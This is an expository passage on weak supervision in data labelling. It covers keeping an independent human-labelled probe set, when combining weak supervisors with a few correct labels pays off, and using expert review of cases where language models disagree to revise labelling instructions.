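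Hakimi and colleagues could establish this only because people had labelled 1,200 comments for testing. Some of their other labelling setups flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition, and a student model could learn that pattern. Independent test answers are therefore more important when labels are cheap, and a developer who buys cheap labels should spend part of the saving on a probe set.

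The value of using weak supervisors also depends on how many correct labels a developer can afford. Li and Cai show that, in their linear model, combining weak supervisors with correct labels can beat any method that uses the correct labels alone. This happens when the correct labels are few relative to the complexity of the task and a mixture of the supervisors captures most of the right answer. A developer who can afford many correct labels has less reason to use the supervisors.

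Detection can also show which labels to improve. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) recommends having experts review the cases where language models disagree and using the experts' feedback to revise the models' labelling instructions. If the supervisor reverses double negatives because of an ambiguous instruction, rewriting that instruction could correct thousands of labels after experts review only a few dozen. Experts should still review some randomly chosen cases to catch errors that the models share.
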